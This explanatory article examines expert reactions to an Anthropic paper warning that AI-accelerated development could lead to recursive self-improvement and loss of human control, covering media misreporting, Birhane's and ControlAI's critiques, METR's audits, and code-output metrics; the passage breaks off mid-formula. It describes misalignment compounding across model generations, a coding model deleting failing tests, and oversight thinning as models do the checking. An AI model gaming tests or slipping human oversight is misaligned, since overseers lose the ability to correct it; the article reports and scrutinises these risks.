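# Expert skepticism of Anthropic's June 2026 loss-of-control warning

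## What Anthropic's June 2026 paper claimed

Anthropic is an American company that develops Claude, a family of AI models that write text and computer code. On 4 June 2026, in a long paper on its website titled *When AI builds itself*, it warned that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that this could lead to humans losing control of AI. News sites around the world reported the warning within a day. Several researchers objected; some called the paper marketing, and some thought its evidence was too thin to support the conclusion. Many news stories also gave a rather inaccurate account of the paper, which makes it harder to tell what the critics were responding to.

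Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote the paper, work at the Anthropic Institute, the part of the company that studies the effects of powerful AI on society. Anthropic formed the institute from three existing teams: one that stress-tests models to find the limits of their abilities, one that studies how people use them, and one that tracks their effect on jobs and the economy. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, led the institute at its launch. By June, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026) identified Favaro as its head. Favaro's background is in arms control. A European Leadership Network profile lists posts at King's College London and the University of Hamburg, and research on how new technologies affect arms control.

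In May 2026 the institute promised to publish detailed information about how much AI tools were speeding up Anthropic's own work, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported, and the June paper provided it. In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, Clark said the company published the information because it likes to give people "a sense of what's coming" and wanted lawmakers to know about recursive self-improvement before they began hearing the term in earnest.

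### Four terms

*Recursive self-improvement* means that an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human direction, and the successor then does the same. The term does not cover a model that writes most of the code for the next model while people decide what the next model should be.

*Loss of control* means that AI systems act outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Favaro and Clark use the phrase without defining it, so readers could take it to mean anything from a company no longer understanding its own product to a science fiction scenario.

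They propose *misalignment* as the cause. A model is misaligned when it pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend. Alignment research is the attempt to prevent this. The term covers small faults as well as large ones, so a coding model that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug is misaligned.

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled human would need. The figures come from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. A model with a one-hour time horizon fails about half of the tasks that would take a skilled human an hour, though it may spend only five minutes on one. Favaro and Clark write in their main text of tasks that models can "reliably" complete. They give the 50% threshold in a footnote, where they add that the trend looks the same at 80%.

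### The argument

Favaro and Clark do not number their steps, but the argument has four.

1. AI already speeds up the development of AI.
2. That trend may continue.
3. If it does, an AI system may become able to build its own successor.
4. The misalignment that is now rare in AI models may then compound from one generation to the next, until people lose control.

Nearly all the data belongs to the first step, and some of it is public. Anthropic cites METR's time horizons: about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026, reached at least sixteen hours, near the top of what METR could measure with its existing tasks. On SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software, scores rose from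 the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published study's results by rerunning its code. AI systems succeeded about a fifth of the time in 2024 and almost always fifteen months later.

But a model that can do long tasks doesn't necessarily make a company move faster, and Favaro and Clark acknowledge that public benchmarks "can't reveal" the effect on AI development itself. For that they use Anthropic's internal records of how much of its code Claude writes, how much each engineer produces and how well Claude does at research. So even the best-supported step depends on figures that outsiders cannot check. Favaro and Clark also write that Claude can work out how to reach a goal and can run an experiment that someone else has specified, but that "large performance gaps persist" when it has to choose the goal. They call much of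 what is missing research taste, meaning judgment about which problems to work on, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

The second step is to extrapolate the growth in time horizons, which used to double about every seven months and, by Anthropic's account, now double about every four. Three doublings a year would raise a time horizon of twelve hours in early 2026 to 96 hours, or more than two working weeks, in early 2027. This roughly matches the paper's forecast that models will become able to do tasks of several days during 2026 and tasks of weeks in 2027.

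Favaro and Clark also argue that AI progress would accelerate even if people kept choosing the research problems. They say AI seldom advances through flashes of insight. The Transformer, the design that all the leading models share, was one, but ideas like that arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Favaro and Clark say Claude is good at. If Claude never acquires the taste to choose problems well, each researcher would still direct far more work than before. But taste may turn out to be "just another AI capability", something models fail at for a while and then pick up, as they did with explaining why a joke is funny.

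Only that last possibility leads to step three. If models never learn to choose their own problems, people will keep setting the direction, AI development will speed up, and no system will build its own successor. The warning about losing control therefore depends on an ability in which Claude still falls well short, on Anthropic's own evidence. Favaro and Clark call it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods could produce it. They write, "We are not there yet, and recursive self-improvement is not inevitable," but add that it could arrive before most institutions are ready. They give no probability, though Axios reported that a month earlier Clark had put the odds of a model training its successor entirely by itself before 2029 at 60% or more.

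Favaro and Clark give step four one sentence. They write that the "rare occurrences of misalignment present in today's models could compound" as models build their successors, growing more frequent and less understood "until we lose control of them". They don't describe a mechanism, but one is easy to imagine. For example, a model with a slight fault might help design, train and check the next one. The fault carries over, perhaps in a worse form, and fewer people are in a position to notice because by then models do most of the checking.

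Anthropic gives no data for this step, such as a count of how often its current models misbehave, a trend from older models to newer ones, or an experiment in which a fault passes from a model to its successor. The compounding is also only one of the outcomes Favaro and Clark consider. They write that models might be well enough aligned, and good enough at research, to solve the problem themselves, or wise enough to stop if they could not. The two say that how this would go is among the things they are least certain about.

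### Three scenarios

Favaro and Clark sort the future into three scenarios and rank them only loosely. In the first, progress stalls. Curves that look exponential may be about to flatten, research taste may not come from more data and computing power, or the world may run short of chips and electricity. Even then, they expect large changes as people put existing models to use, and they mention the more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview found in a few weeks. They include this scenario "for completeness" but do not think it likely, because every capability they can measure has so far followed its curve.

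Anthropic thinks "we're likely heading into" the second scenario, in which AI does most of the work of developing AI while people still choose the research directions and judge the results. A company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000, or of 100,000. The harms Anthropic lists for this scenario, surveillance of whole populations and manipulation tailored to each person, both come from people using AI against other people. The slowest part of the process would still limit its speed, and human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

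The third scenario is full recursive self-improvement. The pace of AI development would then depend on the supply of computing power and on how fast AI systems found more efficient methods, and people would mostly oversee and verify. The loss of control that made the news is one possible outcome of this scenario. Favaro and Clark think AI will probably make AI companies much faster, but they call full recursive self-improvement only "plausible". They worry more about the second and third scenarios than about the first because both leave less time to prepare.

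### What it said about a pause

Favaro and Clark write that the world would be better off with "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development of the most advanced AI models, so that alignment research and social institutions can keep up. They say an effective slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but one that merely let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe.

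Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if developers had systems for verifying what the others were doing, and if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably slowed down too. Its wording, "we expect that we would", is a forecast, which is weaker than a promise. Neither condition held in June 2026.

Favaro and Clark explain that the conditions are hard to meet. Several well-resourced companies in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to confirm that the others had stopped. A training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, its inputs have many other uses, and whoever cheats could take the lead. They cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union as proof that verification can work for a complex technology. But such regimes took decades to build, and Favaro and Clark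 write, "We don't have that long." Anthropic could stop alone immediately, but they think this would achieve much less because it would mainly change who was ahead. The institute commits only to researching verification, bringing policymakers, researchers and rival companies together for discussions, and publishing what comes of them.

The day before, OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, had instead argued in a report quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace of AI development.

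### The headlines

The headlines left out most of the paper's conditions for a pause. SiliconANGLE published *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) the day the paper came out. By the next morning, The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026) and ABC7 Los Angeles' *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control* (2026) were calling the pause a freeze, although the ABC7 story says only that companies should consider slowing or pausing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, included the condition about several labs in several countries, but the Fortune headline said Anthropic was urging a global pause. Some critics read the paper the same way. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) treats it as a return to the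 2023 open letter that asked for a halt to giant AI experiments.

A second, more serious error appears in TheJournal.ie's *Anthropic calls for global 'pause' of AI development* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story that opens by saying the latest models are "beginning to show signs they could escape human control". The same words appear in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI models could escape human control, warns Anthropic* and in Good Morning America's *Anthropic urges pause in AI development, says industry needs 'brake pedal'* (2026), and The Straits Times attributed them to Anthropic in a photo caption. The June paper contains no such statement. Its closest phrase, about rare misalignment, concerns models behaving in unintended ways and does not imply that any of them is escaping the control of the people who run it. Favaro and Clark described loss of control as a conditional future risk, but the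 wire story reported signs of it in current models.

It was reasonable for anyone who heard on 5 June that Anthropic's models were starting to escape to ask for evidence, but Anthropic had not made that claim. One of the most quoted criticisms appeared in the Irish Examiner's *Anthropic call for AI pause a 'clever marketing trick'*, which said the company wanted research to "temporarily pause". Those two words are in the paper, but they come shortly after the word "option". Some outlets were more careful. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quoted the full sentence about the option, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's headline said Anthropic was asking for coordination that would allow a pause.

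ControlAI would have welcomed a real call to stop, since it campaigns for an international ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI more competent than humans across the board. But in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, from the following week, ControlAI compares the headlines with the text and finds no such call. It accuses Anthropic of using "deliberately vague" language so that worried and enthusiastic audiences each hear what they like while the company commits to nothing. Part of its evidence is Clark's CNN interview on the night of the launch. Asked whether Anthropic wanted the industry to slow down, Clark began by saying that the company would keep building.

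ControlAI also posted the piece, *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, on LessWrong, a forum with many readers who follow AI risk. Several replies took Anthropic's side. One reader supplied the rest of Clark's answer, in which he said that the car had a gas pedal and no brake pedal, and that people might one day want to "take our foot off the gas". ControlAI had accused Clark of sidestepping a question about loss of control, but the same reader showed that his answer ended on that subject, with the problem of how to "maintain control over fleets of scientists" larger and faster than any before.

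Another reply defended the position itself, arguing that people who expect AI to go well, given sensible precautions, can want the ability to slow AI development without wanting to use it now, and that people who expect disaster can still count that ability as progress. A further reply objected that ControlAI had called the paper vague on the basis of two quoted sentences and had ignored its long discussion of competition between companies.

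The defenders have the stronger argument about the interview, because ControlAI cut Clark off before the part that weakened its case. ControlAI's criticism about vagueness has merit. Favaro and Clark write that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but they don't specify any of these.

Anthropic's public position hardened after the June paper. Six days later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models and for a government power to block a model's release, but not for a pause. The four risks to test for included loss of control and automated AI research. On 12 September he published an essay saying that companies needed to pace the development of frontier models. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Elon Musk of SpaceX,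 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed him in public within nine hours. This was closer to what the June headlines had announced, though he was still proposing a slower pace, not a halt.

### The critics

Abeba Birhane, who runs the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, responded in the Irish Examiner. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University who has written two books on algorithms and society, spoke to Scientific American. Mark Riedl, a professor of computing at the Georgia Institute of Technology, responded on Bluesky. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime skeptic of large AI models, answered the paper in his newsletter. The Internet Governance Project, which studies internet policy, published its reply on 7 June. Nolan notes that David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, criticized Anthropic well before the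 paper came out.

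## Abeba Birhane's objection that there is "no substantial evidence"

Responding to the June paper, Birhane told the Irish Examiner on 6 June 2026 that there was "no substantial evidence" for Anthropic's claims about Claude's growing autonomy. She called the warning "misleading and overly exaggerated".

Birhane's job is to check what AI companies say. She has a doctorate in cognitive science, but about halfway through it she became more interested in auditing AI models and their training data. She has since served on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI and on Ireland's AI Advisory Council, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *People* page. Her lab opened on 28 November 2024. In its launch notice that day, *The AI Accountability Lab* (2024), Trinity College Dublin said that the lab would audit particular models and datasets and look at whether companies had captured the process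 of regulating them. The MacArthur Foundation has given Trinity $400,000 to support the lab, and in the foundation's profile of her, Birhane says she wants to make sure that companies' claims "actually stand up to scrutiny". Most of this work concerns harm that existing AI systems do, especially to people with little power. Forecasts about future systems are at most a smaller part of it.

She made three claims about the June paper:

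- Anthropic presents its systems "as if they are fully autonomous", when in fact its best models continually need people to check them, including layers of experts and contractors who verify code.
- Anthropic either lacks the evidence for what it says or is "not sharing it".
- Anthropic wants to "abdicate responsibility to their own neural network", so that the people who design the system don't have to answer for it.

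The newspaper's headline quoted her phrase "clever marketing trick" but left out the rest of the sentence, where she said the trick was meant to evade accountability. Her complaint was less about selling Claude than the headline suggests.

### Whether Claude still needs people

Anthropic and Birhane agree that Claude needs at least some human involvement. Favaro and Clark don't call Claude fully autonomous. They write that people still supply the goal and that engineers direct and review the code Claude writes. They say Claude agents ran one open-ended research project from start to finish, but people chose the problem and decided how to score the results.

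The word "autonomous" causes part of the trouble because it can mean either working for hours on an assigned task without help or deciding which task to work on. The June paper's timeline of how Anthropic works labels the present "Autonomous agents", which is accurate in the first sense. A reader who took the label to mean that Claude sets its own goals would think Anthropic was claiming far more than it was.

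The main disagreement is about the trend. Favaro and Clark report that Anthropic's staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often for a year, even on the most open-ended tasks. Birhane's remarks, at least as the newspaper printed them, describe the current situation and don't address whether the need for checking is shrinking.

But corrections may have fallen because Claude's work improved or because staff stopped looking so closely. The second explanation is plausible at a company where code arrives faster than people can review it. Anthropic also charts how often Claude finishes a session without correction, but a Claude model decides which sessions count as successes. An automated Claude reviewer also now checks changes for bugs before they enter the codebase. So Claude already does some of the checking that Birhane attributes to people. Favaro and Clark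 don't mention contractors, and the Irish Examiner article has no figures for them, so it is hard to say how much of the work contractors do.

Outside evidence since June mostly supports Birhane about the present. On 9 June METR (2026) published results from testing Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, but it sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR reported in November that AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important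 parts of model training entirely on its own. Researchers did describe "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon, so her objection may not hold for much longer.

The Irish Examiner overstated the autonomy claim by reporting that Claude itself was developing about 80% of the "coding and upgrading" of the Claude platform. Anthropic's figure was that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. That codebase supports a website as well as training runs, and an engineer can ask for a change, review it and merge it without making any model more capable. A figure for "upgrading" would have to measure how much of the improvement from one Claude to the next came from Claude's own work. Anthropic published no such figure in June, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message*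 pointed out.

### Who could check the figures in June

Tom's Hardware also wrote that every figure behind the warning came from inside Anthropic and that nobody had independently audited any of them. This is slightly overstated, since METR measured the time horizons, and SWE-bench and CORE-Bench are public tests. But it is true of the figures that matter most here, which are meant to show that AI is speeding up work at Anthropic.

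Anthropic had published some of the background. With each major model, it issues a system card that describes how the company tested it, and Favaro and Clark refer readers to the Claude Opus 4.7 card for the method of their productivity survey. Anthropic also issues Risk Reports, in which it argues for its estimate of how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. On 8 May 2026, four weeks before the June paper, METR (2026), an outside organization, published a close review of the part of the February Risk Report on automated research.

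Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the company based this conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was a chance of less than 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 45%.

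Five of the 16 first chose something higher. Anthropic asked those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. The system card for Opus 4.6 disclosed the five answers and the follow-up. But METR learned from correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of its own tests and because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. It found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this.

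These faults made Claude look less capable, the opposite of what Birhane suspected in June, but they still support her point about evidence. The problem with the missing answer came to light because Anthropic let an outsider ask about it. When Birhane spoke, no outsider had published a comparable review of the June figures. METR's access also had limits, because METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, although it did neither.

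METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) separately examined risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In it, METR thanked the four companies for more direct access to non-public information than outside evaluators had previously had. But the report covered a period that ended before the April, May and second-quarter figures in the June paper existed.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, took part in testing Mythos 5, according to Bot Mutiny. But it had no access to the later Mythos 5.1 before release, the Financial Times reported in a story cited in City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. Anthropic gave a version with fewer safeguards to a small number of vetted American organizations. Even full access to a model would not have settled Birhane's question, because finding out how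 often Anthropic's engineers correct Claude, or how much faster they work with it, requires access to the company's records.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR got much closer to those records later in the year. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

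METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, those with a clear right answer. The Associated Press story in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left this limit out of its opening line, which described Anthropic as developing its AI systems twice as quickly.

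The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

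METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, which is a separate figure from the 80% share of merged code. If the pace has doubled, half of today's progress is extra, so on a simple reading AI accounts for 80% of that half, or about 40% of Anthropic's current progress. METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

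There was evidence that AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, and someone outside the company has now seen it, but most of it is still not public. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, this included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. That is a sensible reason for a company worried about the speed of AI development, but a company with something to hide could also use it as cover, and readers can't tell from the published text which is the case. METR itself writes that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

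METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions.

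The August 2026 Risk Report offers a rare chance to compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speedup from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a speedup above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

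Here Birhane was right that Anthropic was holding something back, but what it held back made the acceleration look more serious. Someone who suspected Anthropic of exaggerating would have expected the withheld material to make the acceleration look less serious.

Anthropic now responds to people who want to see the evidence by giving a few outsiders access to it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), the company writes that it wants to be "publicly accountable" but can't publish everything, because some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It has therefore started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees now have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), although Anthropic can still require redactions. In the same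 article, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. The arrangement most lacks repeatability, because another group that doubted METR's estimate would need Anthropic's permission to redo it.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission, could also have asked for an external review of the August Risk Report but had not. By early December, the Anthropic Institute did not appear to have published anything from the discussions it had promised in June.

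The strength of the "no substantial evidence" objection therefore depends on which claim it is about. There is now reasonable evidence that AI is speeding up the improvement of Anthropic's models, though most readers have to trust METR's estimate. That estimate measures something different from the June paper's own numbers, such as lines of code per engineer, so it doesn't verify them. It also has no bearing on whether misalignment would compound from one model to the next, the step for which Favaro and Clark gave no data.

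### Whether a warning shifts the blame

Favaro and Clark's wording gives some support to Birhane's charge about responsibility. They titled the paper *When AI builds itself*, and in their sentence about losing control, they describe misalignment compounding and models building their successors without mentioning anyone who trains a model, decides that it is safe enough or switches it on. A reader could conclude that the danger is something Claude might do, and that Anthropic is worried about it but not responsible for it.

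Elsewhere they make clear that people are the ones acting. They write that "we are delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems", and that the outcome depends partly on what people choose to do. They also say that a single company could pause immediately, which a company would be unlikely to point out if it were trying to pass responsibility to its neural network.

It is hard to see how a warning of this kind could reduce the responsibility of the company that gives it. A warning on a ladder moves some responsibility to the buyer because the buyer can then climb more carefully or choose a different ladder. Someone who reads in the newspaper that AI may escape human control can't do much about it. Governments can, and once they know about a danger they share responsibility for dealing with it, but that doesn't reduce the company's share. Anthropic has also put in writing that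 it foresaw the harm, so if the harm occurred, it could not claim that nobody had thought of it.

Some Anthropic staff have gone further. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the company later in 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, publicly agreed with his central warning. City AM reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He considered the risk from current models low. Such statements make it harder for Anthropic to avoid blame later.

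But a different version of Birhane's charge seems right to a significant extent. Anthropic shifts responsibility to its competitors more than to Claude. Coxon said that people at the company understand the stakes but are "locked in a race", believing that no one else will act responsibly. Samuel Marks, who leads its work on supervising AI systems, gave a similar explanation and added commercial incentives. Favaro and Clark also argue that stopping alone would achieve much less. This reasoning may well be correct, but every leading company can use it, and then nobody is responsible for how fast they all go.

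Birhane's own research provides a more concrete example of an AI company moving responsibility elsewhere. The AI Accountability Lab's *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort et al., 2026), which she co-wrote, examined the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and DeepSeek as they stood on 6 November 2025. Four annotators, working in pairs, answered 59 questions about each service's terms, and one of them, who had experience with legal terms, settled any differences. All six companies, including Anthropic, made the user solely responsible for ensuring that the AI's output met the company's rules. They also placed liability for the output on the user and accepted none themselves. None promised that the output would be accurate or explained how a user could control it.

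The AI Accountability Lab recommends that consumer authorities investigate whether users can meet these duties at all, and says new rules may be needed to limit how much liability companies can pass on. A working paper discussed in Equitable Growth's *Terms and conditions for generative AI users outline a new legal framework* raises a similar concern about the United States, where one-sided terms can act as "liability shields".

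This shows that Anthropic limits its liability, but it's weak evidence about the June paper. The terms assign responsibility to the customer, not to the neural network. They also cover ordinary use, such as a chatbot giving a wrong answer or copying protected text. They don't settle what Anthropic would owe to people who never used Claude but were hurt because the company lost control of it. Favaro and Clark don't discuss that question either, and given Birhane's concern, it is the most obvious omission from their paper.

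### Other reactions in Ireland

Alan Smeaton, a professor of computing at Dublin City University, discussed the warning on Newstalk radio on 5 June in *AI needs to be slowed down warns Anthropic co-founder* (2026), which the station released only as audio.

The Irish Examiner article also quoted Ian Dodson, who founded and runs AICertified, an education company in Dublin. He was friendlier to Anthropic. In February 2026 President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Claude after Anthropic refused to remove safeguards that kept Claude from making autonomous decisions about killing people in war. Dodson thought Anthropic now had a reputation as "the moral guys" and had decided to live up to it. He said shareholders' interests rarely match those of consumers, but that this time they did.

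Dodson also took the technology more seriously than Birhane did. He thought AI might eventually no longer need people "to have their hand on the wheel", though he did not expect an apocalypse. He considered AI's potential to threaten modern encryption one of the biggest warning signs. If a system could do that without human oversight, he said, every company and country would want one, which would lead to an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons.

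## Claude's share of the code and the eightfold rise in output

Most of the June paper's evidence that AI is speeding up Anthropic's work concerns code. Favaro and Clark write that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, and that engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. They also report a poll in which research staff estimated that they got about four times as much done with AI as without it.

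Getting from these numbers to faster AI development takes two steps. The first converts lines of code into uplift, meaning how many times more a person produces with AI than without it. The second converts uplift into overall progress, the rate at which Anthropic's models improve, which depends on computing power as well as people. The multiple shrinks at both steps, and most of the disagreement is about by how much.

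### How Anthropic counts code

The 80% figure counts lines merged into production code that Anthropic's tracking can attribute to Claude. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude edit and run code itself. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but according to a footnote, their figure includes scripts and experimental code. Favaro and Clark consider 80% conservative because the tracking misses some of Claude's lines and because some of the remaining lines were generated automatically by other software, not typed by a human. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August, Anthropic was describing Claude's share only as a "large majority".

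Favaro and Clark measure the eightfold rise against 2021 to 2025 at the start of the paper, but against 2024 further down. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and rose during 2025, so the two comparisons can't both give exactly eight. The first baseline is probably a slip for 2021 to 2024, which Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, used when he analyzed the figure in July. Output had reached 2.5 times the 2021 to 2024 level by the last quarter of 2025. Even if it had been that high all year, including 2025 would cut the multiple only to about six, counting each year equally.

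Favaro and Clark also apply the figure to "the typical engineer", which suggests a median. Kwa points out that it is a mean, calculated by dividing total lines by the number of people who merged any code in the previous twelve months. A few people who each run many copies of Claude at once could raise it a lot.

If each engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% is still 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. People are probably not typing more code than they did before Claude, and Favaro and Clark quote one employee who hadn't written any for about five months. More likely, the tracking misses much of Claude's code, or other software now generates more of the rest. So Claude's true share is probably well above 80%.

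Favaro and Clark make the main objection to the eightfold figure themselves. They write that lines of code measure "quantity over quality" and that eight times is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". They still think the figure indicates an acceleration, because Anthropic does not reward people for writing more lines. They also say that Claude's code was somewhat worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good, though not all their colleagues agree.

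### Why more code is not the same as more progress

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had examined an earlier claim about Claude's share. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later he said in an interview that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it held on many teams but not uniformly. According to Redwood's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which draws partly on private conversations with employees, Claude was then writing about half of the company's merged code and reached 90% only on a minority of teams. The company-wide share would have been closer to 90% if it had included every script that somebody found useful once.

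Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish the number officially and say what it covered, and Anthropic did both in the June footnote. Redwood also guessed that Amodei's prediction would come true nine to fifteen months after he made it. That guess looks about right, since the official figure of more than 80% came after fourteen months.

But Redwood Research also thought 90% would be less impressive than it sounds, and would probably mean engineers were less than twice as productive. AI makes low-value code easier to produce, so people ask for more of it, and Claude's share of the lines rises while the company achieves little more. One reader replied that engineers at good companies answer for what they merge, so such a small gain would mean the quality of merged code had fallen a lot. That doesn't follow, because good code can still have little value.

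In one example from Favaro and Clark, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand in Anthropic's API, the interface through which other programs use Claude. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Favaro and Clark list it among the work that would not have happened without Claude. The fixes are worth something to Anthropic, but presumably less than four years of an engineer's time, or somebody would have started on them earlier.

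METR calls low-value but time-consuming jobs of this kind "Cadillac tasks", and it found many of them in its own staff's work. It studied 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared these estimates with the time its staff spent. The seven people in the study worked between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on the tasks they gave to Claude. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on how much more productive the seven became. In eight of one person's code changes that METR examined, about half the estimated time was for work the person would not have done without AI.

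The same study suggests that lines of code are only a partial measure of work. For one employee, the number of lines committed each day explained about 46% of the variation in the language model's estimates of how much work the employee had done.

The amount of code is also growing everywhere. Favaro and Clark mention that GitHub, where much of the world's software is built, recorded about one billion commits (saved changes) in 2025 and was receiving 275 million a week by the middle of 2026. That is about 14 times the 2025 rate, and few people would say that software is improving 14 times as fast.

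### Converting code into uplift

In a note dated 8 July 2026, Kwa tried to estimate uplift from the eightfold figure. The conclusions are his own, and some of his METR colleagues disagree with them. Claude checked the mathematics, but no other person did.

Kwa splits a researcher's work into coding and everything else, such as thinking, writing and communicating. He cautiously assumes that AI speeds up only the coding. His model has three inputs:

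- β (beta) is the share of working time that went to coding before AI.
- g is the number of times more code a person produces per hour of coding with AI.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily extra code makes up for a lack of other work. At zero, code is useless without a matching amount of other work, like a left shoe without a right one. When σ is high, one can largely replace the other.

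Outsiders can't observe g. They can observe M, the rise in total code, which depends both on g and on how much of the day people now spend coding. If researchers divide their time so as to get the most research done, then uplift, U, is

U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

and the rise in total code is

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1).

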